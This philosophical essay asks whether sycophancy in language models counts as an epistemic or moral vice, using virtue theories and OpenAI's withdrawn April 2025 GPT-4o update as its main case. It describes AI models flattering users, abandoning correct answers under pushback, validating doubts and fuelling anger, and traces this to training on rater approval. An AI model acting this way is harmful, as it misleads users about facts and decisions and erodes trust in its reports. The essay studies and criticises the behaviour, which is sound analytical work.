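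Van Eyghen (2025), in *AI algorithms as (un)virtuous knowers*, considers what follows if intellectual virtue is just behaving similarly to virtuous people. Algorithms could then surpass humans in unbiased perception and in avoiding stereotypes, though humans would probably remain better at creativity and intellectual autonomy. If the same approach is applied to vice, an AI system can have a vice just by behaving similarly to people who have it, so a model that abandons correct answers the way a spineless adviser does would share the adviser's vice.

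The behavioural approach attributes vices too easily. Aristotle's obsequious person and his flatterer behave in much the same way but have different vices, and an answering machine that said "What a good idea!" whenever the caller paused would behave like an obsequious person, at least for a minute or two. A defender of the approach could require the resemblance to hold across many kinds of situation. But that resemblance would matter mainly as evidence of something in the system that produces it, which is close to the ordinary idea of a trait.

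Whether an AI system can have a virtue depends heavily on the definition. Tabaczek's *Virtuous AI?* approaches the question through Thomas Aquinas. On a thin definition, a virtue is a stable and reliable disposition to use some power, and it helps the agent grow towards perfection. An AI system could arguably have a virtue of this kind. Tabaczek thinks it highly unlikely that anyone could design an AI system with moral or intellectual virtue on Aquinas's full account.

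### Trait, way of thinking or faulty faculty

Driver excludes stupidity from the vices and Cassam excludes Alzheimer's disease, so a model's sycophancy might also be just a defect in one of its faculties. A defect is a failure to do what something is for, so whether sycophancy is a defect depends on what a language model is for. Ohlhorst discusses a proposal by Simion and Kelp that an AI system's function can come either from its designers' purpose or from its history of success and use. If developers meant to build an accurate assistant, sycophancy is a malfunction. But if training rewarded agreement because raters liked it, a sycophantic model is doing what training selected it to do, and by that standard it is not malfunctioning.

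The way models give in also counts against the idea that they have a defective faculty. A model that drops a correct answer when the user asks "Are you sure?" has just shown that it can answer the question. It is more like a student who knows the answer but loses her nerve than someone whose eyesight is too poor to read a sign.

A character trait is supposed to be stable, and the evidence that sycophancy is stable in AI systems is mixed. Ordinary chatbots are sycophantic without being asked to be, and with millions of different users. But Naveed and Fain could make a single model give in or stand firm under pressure just by changing its instructions, whereas few obsequious people would become frank because someone told them to. Ye and colleagues also showed that "sycophancy" covers several behaviours, which need not occur together.

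Zare (2026), in *Functional Emotion Without Character*, gives two more reasons to doubt that an AI system can have a vice. Kovač and colleagues (2024) found that the values models express become less stable as a conversation gets longer. Chen and colleagues (2025) found that researchers can monitor and adjust a model's character traits along identifiable directions in its internal activity. Zare infers that a model's persona is a setting that people can control, not a commitment that maintains itself. The first finding supports this better than the second, since a blow to the head changed Phineas Gage's character and Driver still counts the resulting trait as his.

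Sycophancy fits Cassam's third category, ways of thinking, better because a way of thinking, such as wishful thinking, does not have to be stable. Zare's formal sketch of an agent helps show where the thinking might go wrong. At each step t, the agent is in an internal state xₜ and takes an action aₜ = π(xₜ, ĉₜ), where π is its policy and ĉₜ is its estimate of the situation, which may differ from the real situation, cₜ.

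Suppose a user wrongly insists that a medicine is safe for infants. One model takes the user's confidence as good evidence and agrees, so its estimate ĉₜ is wrong. Another represents the claim as false but agrees anyway, so its estimate is right but its policy is bad. The first model is like a gullible person and the second like an obsequious one, though their replies could be identical. The experiment by Shapira and colleagues with an independent grader suggests that deference about facts is often the gullible kind of error. Cassam counts gullibility as a vice in people, and a model could have it too if what goes on inside the model is thinking.

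### Whether anyone is thinking

*Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence* rejects this last condition. The 2025 paper holds that only an epistemic agent, roughly a being that forms and revises beliefs, can deserve or fail to deserve trust, and that language models are not epistemic agents because they can't internally test, withdraw or defend claims. It attributes this lack to their architecture and holds that it remains even when their answers are accurate. If this is right, a language model's sycophancy can't be a way of thinking, because the model doesn't think.

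The claim that models can't test or withdraw anything is hard to reconcile with how they behave. Claude Opus 5, for example, gave somewhat more weight to experts and textbooks than to users when a claim contradicted its answer. A critic who objects that only the text changes, with no belief behind it, has to explain what a belief is beyond an internal state that guides answers and responds to evidence.

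Zare takes a less sweeping position, accepting that models have internal states that function in some ways like emotions. Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) found representations of emotion concepts in Claude Sonnet 4.5, and altering them changed the model's rate of sycophancy. Zare regards this as good evidence that the states affect behaviour, but not that the model feels anything or has a character. Zare defines character as a stable, integrated organisation of emotional dispositions that people can judge to be virtuous, vicious or neutral.

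Zare argues that character has three requirements that current language models don't meet. First, something must be at stake for the system itself. A robot can't ignore its own flat battery the way a language model can ignore a sentence describing one. Second, the system needs continuity over time, so that past events change how it evaluates new ones. A stored record of old conversations isn't enough if the model just reads it as more text. Third, the system needs a model of itself that ties this history to lasting values. Vice would then be a stable attraction to inappropriate states, and a future system that met all three requirements could be vicious as easily as virtuous.

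This is the most detailed case against calling a current model vicious, but it concerns character in Aristotle's sense. Someone who judges traits by their effects can question each requirement. Cassam counts pedantry and long-windedness as vices, and neither obviously depends on having something to lose. A man who can no longer form memories may still be arrogant towards his nurses. Zare could answer that the man became arrogant while he still had a continuous history. But a model acquires its dispositions in training, which Zare agrees can change them substantially. The remaining difference is that the man lived through the events that shaped him. This matters to Aristotle, who thinks people form their characters by what they repeatedly do, but it is hard to see why it should matter to Driver, who allows that an accident can give someone a vice overnight. Zare also concedes having argued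 for the necessity of the three conditions without demonstrating it.

Zare proposes a test that could help both sides. Researchers would steer a model's internal states for a sustained period, stop, and observe whether the model returned to its earlier pattern without being reminded of the original prompt. They would compare it with a second model that behaved the same way in ordinary tests but for a different reason. To study sycophancy, they could train one model to agree with users and instruct another to do so, then steer both towards candour. If only the trained model returned to agreeing, its sycophancy would look more like a trait. If both did, the test would have failed to distinguish them. Either result would concern how stable the disposition is, not whether it is bad, since good and bad dispositions can be equally stable.

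### An artificial vice

In "Programmed to please" (*AI and Ethics*, February 2026), Cody Turner and Nir Eisikovits call sycophancy in AI an "artificial vice" and trace it to training on human ratings. According to *Philosophical analysis of sycophancy as artificial vice rooted in RLHF* (2026), a summary of the article, they use Aristotle's distinction between obsequiousness and flattery, calling the model obsequious and the companies that profit from it flatterers. They also outline training methods that might cultivate artificial virtue instead.

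In *AI chatbots can prioritize flattery over facts*, a shorter piece for The Conversation, Eisikovits and Turner say that "sycophancy" describes a chatbot's patterns of behaviour and not its character traits. Whether the two statements are consistent depends on what "artificial" means. If an artificial vice is a real vice in an artificial thing, as artificial light is real light, the statements conflict, because for Aristotle a vice is a settled state of character. If it only looks like a vice, as an artificial flower only looks like a flower, they are consistent, but the model then has no vice in Aristotle's sense. Turner and Eisikovits could avoid the problem by following Cassam instead of Aristotle, since a way of thinking can be a vice without being a character trait, but they would still have to show that the model thinks.

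Calling the model obsequious and the company a flatterer raises difficulties. Like Aristotle's obsequious person, the model has no further aim, but the same is true of a thermometer, so lacking one is not enough to make something obsequious. Aristotle's obsequious person also believes that he has a duty not to hurt people, and the model would need something like that belief to resemble him fully. The company has the flatterer's motive, but the model does the flattering. Similarly, a casino owner might hire a sincerely obsequious host because gamblers stay longer when someone admires their play. The owner would then be exploiting the gamblers without personally praising them.

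Turner's announcement for a talk at Bentley University's *Philosophy Research Colloquium* avoids the division by stating that AI sycophancy itself can take the form of both obsequiousness and flattery. This makes sense if the vice belongs to a larger system that combines the company's aim with the model's praise. It makes less sense if the vice belongs to the model alone, since the model gains nothing from pleasing the user.

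Users are also part of the explanation. Eisikovits and Turner recall that when OpenAI replaced an older model with ChatGPT 5 in the summer of 2025, many subscribers complained that they had lost an enthusiastically agreeable companion. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, admitted that the company had botched the change, and it restored access to the old model. A company may be flattering its customers when it gives them the agreeable product they demand, but it is not the only source of that demand.

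### Raters, committees and companies

If the model can't have a vice, the people whose preferences shaped it might have one together. In the conference paper *Human-in-the-feedback-loop*, Humphreys (2025) asks whether combining human preferences in training can produce a collective epistemic vice. Humphreys deliberately avoids treating the model as an agent and asks whether harmful traits that arise this way could count as "non-agential" vices of AI.

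A simplified example shows why the vice might belong to no single rater. Suppose 1,000 people compare pairs of equally accurate answers, and each chooses the more agreeable one 56% of the time. This is a slight preference, about as strong as the strongest that Sharma and colleagues estimated for any one feature of a response. A preference model trained on these choices scores the agreeable answer slightly higher, so an assistant that always picks the highest-scoring answer will pick the agreeable one every time. Real training is less extreme because raters also reward other qualities, but it can still turn a weak tendency in many people into a strong one in the system.

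Philosophers have faced a similar question about institutions. *Can There Be Institutional Virtues?* (2009) notes that people call juries fair-minded and research teams tenacious, and considers whether such a group is only the sum of its members or also a collective in its own right. Suppose all the members of a committee are open-minded, but its rules forbid them to read any evidence that arrives late. The committee regularly misses important facts, so it is closed-minded in its effects although none of its members is. Philosophers disagree about whether this is literally a vice. When an official review criticised the thoughtlessness of Britain's Home Office, it was either describing the institution itself or using a figure of speech for the failings of officials. Miranda Fricker's idea of an institutional ethos, which plays the same role in an institution as character does in a person,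 supports the literal reading.

Unlike a committee's members, who know what they are deciding and can discuss whether to change the rules, the raters may never meet and have no common policy on flattery. Their combined preferences are more like a traffic jam, which results from many drivers' small decisions and regularly does harm without being anybody's vice. A defender of non-agential vice would have to explain why a pattern of preferences qualifies as a vice and a traffic jam does not. Even if the raters did have a vice, it is unclear why it should count as a vice "of AI".

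*AI's Epistemic Harm* (2025), an article in *Philosophy & Technology*, traces moral and political bias in AI models to the preferences of designers and of the workers who label training data. It argues that the resulting models get in the way of effective inquiry. Cassam originally identified epistemic vices by this kind of damage. But the designers, the workers and the model all contribute to it, so the damage alone isn't enough to determine which of them has a vice.

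Of these candidates, the company most resembles an institution of the kind Fricker has in mind. It has rules, goals and people who can discuss them. It can also notice that a model flatters users and act on it, as OpenAI did when it withdrew its update to GPT-4o. If a company kept releasing models without checking whether they misled people, one could call it careless on the same grounds as the committee with the bad rule, and the model's sycophancy would be a product of that vice.

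## Whether each account counts a sycophantic model as vicious

Even if a language model can have traits in the sense that "vice" requires, its sycophancy might be harmless, or harmful without deserving criticism. Driver, Bradley and Cassam would use different tests to decide whether it is a vice. An update to GPT-4o, one of the models in ChatGPT, illustrates the differences. OpenAI released the update in April 2025 and withdrew it within days because it had made the model too sycophantic.

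### The update and its withdrawal

According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. By Sunday it could see that the model was not behaving as intended, and late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions to the model, to reduce the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. While the update was in use, the model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger, urged them to act on impulse and reinforced their negative emotions. OpenAI acknowledged that this behaviour raised concerns about users' mental health, risky decisions and emotional dependence on the model.

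OpenAI did not intend any of this. It trains its models using several reward signals, including whether responses are correct, safe and liked by users. The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial on their own, including a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that together the changes weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), a post on the company's forum, quotes OpenAI's admission that it had focused too much on short-term feedback, which made the responses "overly supportive but disingenuous".

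Before the release, OpenAI gave the new version to a small number of users, who seemed to like it. The company's standard evaluations also looked good, though none tracked sycophancy. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI released the update anyway and later described this as "the wrong call". A company has little reason to invent such an admission, but outsiders can't easily check its explanation of the causes.

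### Driver's balance of good and harm

On Driver's account, the model's sycophancy was a vice if it systematically did more harm than good in the actual world. OpenAI describes several kinds of harm but doesn't estimate how many people suffered them. *AI Sycophancy: Impacts, Harms & Questions* (Nguyen, Meyer and Levine, 2025) collects reports that link sycophantic chatbots to financial losses, medical harm, delusions and self-harm. These reports concern chatbots in general and can't show how common such harms are. Nguyen, Meyer and Levine think that researchers still understand the effects poorly.

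The number of cases matters because praise may usually do a little good and occasionally do great harm. Suppose 10,000 people use the model, and most get 1 unit of good from its encouragement, but a few act on it and lose 2,000 units each. If 4 people lose, the good totals 9,996 units and the harm 8,000, so Driver would have to call the trait a virtue. If 6 people lose, the good totals 9,994 units and the harm 12,000, so the trait is a vice. OpenAI's trial measured what users liked, so it would have picked up the small benefits but could easily have missed the great harms. A man who has just been told he is right to leave his job may well give the reply a thumbs-up.

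Hartman and Bronson think Driver should measure a trait by its average effect rather than its total effect. The choice doesn't change whether sycophancy is a vice, because the average is negative whenever the total is, but it greatly affects how serious the vice is. OpenAI's first post on the subject, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, put ChatGPT's weekly users at 500 million. Measured by total effect, the sycophancy of such a widely used model could be far worse than any obsequious person's, even if each of its compliments did less harm.

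The verdict also depends on which period counts. *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem*, a commentary on the episode, says that ChatGPT had been reinforcing some users' delusions for a while and that the update made this much worse. The extreme sycophancy of the April version lasted less than a week, but ChatGPT's general readiness to agree goes back further, so a verdict on that broader trait must also count the effects of much milder flattery. Driver counts long-term consequences, which may outlast the trait itself. If a man left his job on 26 April at the model's urging and was still out of work a year later, that whole year would count against the trait.

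Driver also judges traits relative to a context. Hartman and Bronson take her to mean that two contexts are worth separating when the difference between them explains why the same trait does good in one and harm in the other. Helping someone with a spreadsheet and advising someone on whether to leave their husband might be two such contexts. OpenAI noticed that people were using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice more than they had a year earlier. The same degree of agreeableness could therefore have been harmless in 2024 and a vice in 2025, even if the model had not changed.

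If users learned to discount the model's praise, its sycophancy would apparently stop being a vice among them, like obsequiousness in the town where nobody takes compliments seriously, though it could still have been a vice in April 2025. But users may find it hard to discount the praise. Cheng and colleagues found that people trusted a reply less when told it came from an AI but were no less influenced by it.

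Users who discount the model's praise also lose guidance. A student might show the model ten essays, six of them good, and receive praise for all ten. Ignoring the praise would keep her from handing in the four bad essays with false confidence, but she still couldn't tell which six are good. Hartman and Bronson read Driver as counting whatever prevents people from flourishing as a bad consequence. On that reading, the student's lost guidance could keep the trait a vice even among sceptical users. However, she has lost guidance only compared with what a better adviser would have told her, so Driver needs a baseline for the comparison, which her definition doesn't supply.

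Hartman would also count the trait's effects in nearby possible worlds. In some of them, OpenAI trusted its users' ratings for another two months before it noticed anything wrong. The harm in those worlds counts against the trait, so the company's quick reaction in the actual world does not make the trait any better.

### Bradley's comparisons

Bradley's view requires an alternative trait for comparison. OpenAI had to choose between the April version and its predecessor, which it describes as more balanced, so the predecessor's behaviour can serve as the alternative. The company also compared the two versions in its trial with users. Bradley could approve of that comparison but not of the measure, because the company looked at how much people liked each version and had little information about what happened to them afterwards.

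A candid model would tell people kindly that a plan was bad. Compared with that, the April model's sycophancy looks like a vice wherever someone has a decision to make or a fact to get right. In experiments by Cheng and colleagues, for example, people were less willing to repair a quarrel after a reply that took their side than after a critical one. The comparison is arguably unfair if developers can't produce a candid model, and Shapira and colleagues found that making two small models less deferential also made them reject more good corrections. But OpenAI could at least have kept the more balanced version it already had.

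A cold model gives accurate answers without warmth. Suppose a man wants to put the rest of his savings into a failing shop. The cold model lists six reasons against it, but he feels insulted and goes ahead without finishing the list. If a sycophantic model tells him to trust his instincts, he also goes ahead. He loses his savings either way, but he enjoys the conversation with the sycophantic model. The cold model would be much better for him if he were willing to read the whole list. By this comparison, sycophancy is a vice only if enough people listen to an adviser they dislike. That probably varies with the subject, since a curt answer about the dose of a medicine is as easy to use as a friendly one.

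Bradley compares traits with other traits, and having no model at all isn't a trait. People may have been better off with the April version of ChatGPT than without it because it helped them with their taxes and homework, while its sycophancy made their lives worse. Comparing that version with no model would show whether the product was worth having. It would isolate the effect of sycophancy only for someone who used the model purely for praise, and without the model that person might have turned to a friend who was also a flatterer.

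### Cassam and the user's knowledge

On Cassam's account, the model's sycophancy was an epistemic vice if it systematically obstructed knowledge and deserved criticism. The first condition is easier to meet. If the model represents the flaw in a plan internally and praises the plan anyway, it fails to share what it knows. Even if language models know nothing, they can pass on other people's knowledge. Many people have written about why certain businesses fail, for example, and a model trained on that writing can warn a user who plans to start one. If it praises the plan instead, it keeps those warnings from the user. Similarly, a librarian who hid a book would obstruct the sharing of knowledge even if she had never read it.

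Sycophancy can deprive users of knowledge even when they deserve the praise. For Cassam, knowledge requires a belief to have both a reliable source and a rational basis. A belief based on a quack's diagnosis, Dolin's example, lacks a reliable source. Suppose a user of the April model wrote a good business plan and believed it was good because the model praised it. She had some rational basis for trusting the model if it had been right about most other things. But if it would have praised a bad plan just as warmly, its praise was no more reliable than the quack's diagnosis, so on Cassam's view she did not know that her plan was good. Driver's theory of intellectual vice can't account for this loss, because the user's belief was true.

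OpenAI's list of harms includes validating doubts, which can take away knowledge that someone already has, as the false stories about the MMR vaccine did. Other items on the list fit Cassam's theory badly. If the model inflames a man's anger at his brother, he may know everything relevant about their quarrel and still do something he regrets. Driver can count that damage, but for Cassam it is epistemic damage only if the anger also kept the man from knowing something.

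Nobody knows how many of the model's users lost knowledge in these ways. Still, the loss follows fairly directly whenever people rely on praise they would have received regardless of merit. Unlike Driver, Cassam also doesn't have to weigh this loss against the pleasure of the conversation. He can therefore be more confident that the trait obstructed knowledge than Driver can be that it did more harm than good.

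### The model, its maker or neither

On Cassam's account, the trait is a vice only if it also reflects badly on the model as a thinker, which depends partly on what counts as the model. OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024 and made five major updates to its personality and helpfulness within a year. If it was one model throughout, it had the trait for less than a week, which looks more like a temporary condition than part of its character. If the April version was a separate model, it was sycophantic throughout its short existence. OpenAI used the same name for every version, but that doesn't settle whether they were all the same model.

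Dolin's prematurely humble woman grew up among know-it-alls. Like the model, she defers too easily, but Dolin thinks she doesn't deserve criticism. If her wish to think well excuses her, that excuse doesn't apply to the model, which became more sycophantic because OpenAI changed its rewards, not because it was trying to improve its thinking. If the way other people treated her excuses her, the model has the same excuse, and whoever trained it deserves the criticism.

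OpenAI's conduct is open to criticism. The company had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, but it had no test for it before release and went ahead despite some testers' doubts. It accepts that it was responsible for interpreting users' feedback correctly. One bad decision is weak evidence of a bad trait, but the missing test was an ongoing gap in how the company checked its models, and one could reasonably call that careless. OpenAI promised to close the gap and to treat problems with a model's behaviour as grounds for blocking future releases.

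Carelessness is a different trait from sycophancy, however. Cassam's definition requires the trait that obstructs knowledge to deserve criticism itself. If only OpenAI deserves criticism, the model's sycophancy would obstruct knowledge and be harmful without being a vice. Someone could avoid this result by attributing the sycophancy to a larger system made up of the model and the company.

Cassam thinks the Taliban's fault doesn't clear the young man in the Swat Valley, and OpenAI's fault doesn't automatically clear the model either. Cassam could criticise GPT-4o too if it had a character as a thinker and its sycophancy were part of that character. If it had no such character, and OpenAI had run every reasonable test, the sycophancy would have reflected badly on nobody, like a side effect that a careful drug trial missed.

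The table sets out the verdicts on the April model's sycophancy, still assuming that a model can have traits.

| Account | Condition for vice | Verdict | How firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driver, users in April 2025 | More harm than good | A vice if rare disasters outweighed common small benefits | Conditional, since OpenAI gave no count of the harm |
| Driver, users who discount praise | More harm than good among them | Not a vice, unless lost guidance counts as harm | Conditional |
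| Hartman | More harm than good, counting nearby worlds | As for Driver, but the quick withdrawal makes no difference | Conditional |
| Bradley, against a candid model | Worse effects than candour | A vice | Fairly firm for decisions and questions of fact |
| Bradley, against a cold model | Worse effects than coldness | A vice if enough people heed an adviser they dislike | Conditional |
| Cassam | Obstructs knowledge and reflects badly on the model | Obstructive, but a vice only if it reflects badly on the model | Fairly firm on obstruction, conditional on criticism |

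### Bad by definition

*When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy* (Li, Barry and colleagues, 2026) defines sycophancy as behaviour that prioritises affirming a user's beliefs, preferences or self-image in a way that reduces epistemic integrity, independent reasoning or appropriate correction. Epistemic integrity here means staying grounded in truth and evidence, and challenging users when necessary. If sycophancy reduces epistemic integrity by definition, it may seem to follow that every sycophantic model has an epistemic vice, even if it doesn't meet the conditions above.

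Li and colleagues classify a response as sycophantic if the user expresses or implies a view, the response moves towards that view, and the movement makes the response epistemically worse, for instance by removing a necessary caveat. In one of their examples, a user complains that an adviser is overreacting and asks for confirmation that a paper's introduction is clear enough for a top conference. A response that calls the adviser too cautious and discourages further revision is sycophantic, but one that praises the introduction's strengths and suggests checking for reviewers' likely concerns is not.

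This definition alone doesn't establish that the April model had a vice, because someone first has to show that the model's behaviour fits it. A researcher who finds that a model agreed with 800 of 1,000 users still has to show that the agreement made a response worse before counting that case as sycophantic in this sense.

Even then, the researcher would not yet have shown how the response affects the user. A response that omits a needed caveat is defective even if it misleads no one, but Driver's and Cassam's accounts depend on its effects. Li and colleagues assess real-world impact separately, after deciding whether a response is sycophantic. Their rule also applies to single responses, so it can't establish that a model has a lasting trait or that the trait deserves criticism. They don't claim that it can; they wanted to help evaluators distinguish sycophancy from ordinary kindness.

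It may do that reasonably well. Three people used the rule to label 48 invented exchanges. On Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance, they scored 0.72 on whether agreeing with the user had made a response worse, but only 0.46 on whether the user had expressed a view at all. Two of the three had co-written the paper, so people new to the rule might agree less often.

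The definition may also leave out some of what went wrong in April 2025. If the model fuelled someone's justified anger without saying anything false or one-sided, the response might not count as sycophantic, although OpenAI included fuelling anger in its description of the problem. Li and colleagues discuss a rival view that sycophancy includes behaviour that aims to please users, even if nobody has shown that it reduces epistemic integrity. That view is a better starting point for an effects-based theory of vice because it leaves open whether sycophancy is bad.

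### From a vicious trait to a vicious model

If the April model's sycophancy was a vice, then the model was vicious in the weak sense of having at least one vice, as nearly everyone is. In a stronger sense, being vicious means being bad on the whole, and one bad trait among many useful ones doesn't establish that. OpenAI's evaluations before the release, which covered abilities such as mathematics and coding, had generally looked good.

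A model's traits affect one another, which complicates judging the whole model by adding up their effects. If a model is right about chemistry, history and tax law, users have good reason to believe it when it praises their plans, so its flattery can do more damage than that of a model they have learned to distrust. Its accuracy on other subjects then contributes to the harm as well as being a benefit to weigh against it. For the same reason, a knowledgeable doctor who tells patients what they want to hear may do more harm than a known quack.

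A model's good traits can also be hard to separate from its bad ones. OpenAI remarked in its first post that desirable qualities, such as being supportive, can have unintended side effects. Affirmation that comforts a grieving user may ruin one with a bad investment idea. If one disposition produces both responses, Driver has to weigh the comfort against the ruin or treat the two conversations as separate contexts. If two dispositions produce them, the model has a virtue and a vice, and its developers may find it difficult to remove the vice without weakening the virtue.

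Bradley's method could apply to whole models, by comparing each with the available alternatives. OpenAI in effect made such a comparison when it restored the previous version. The update had also included changes meant to improve the model's use of memory and give it fresher data, and the company presumably gave these up along with the sycophancy. But its decision doesn't imply that the April model was bad on the whole, because OpenAI needed to decide only whether the sycophancy was serious enough to outweigh whatever else the update had improved.
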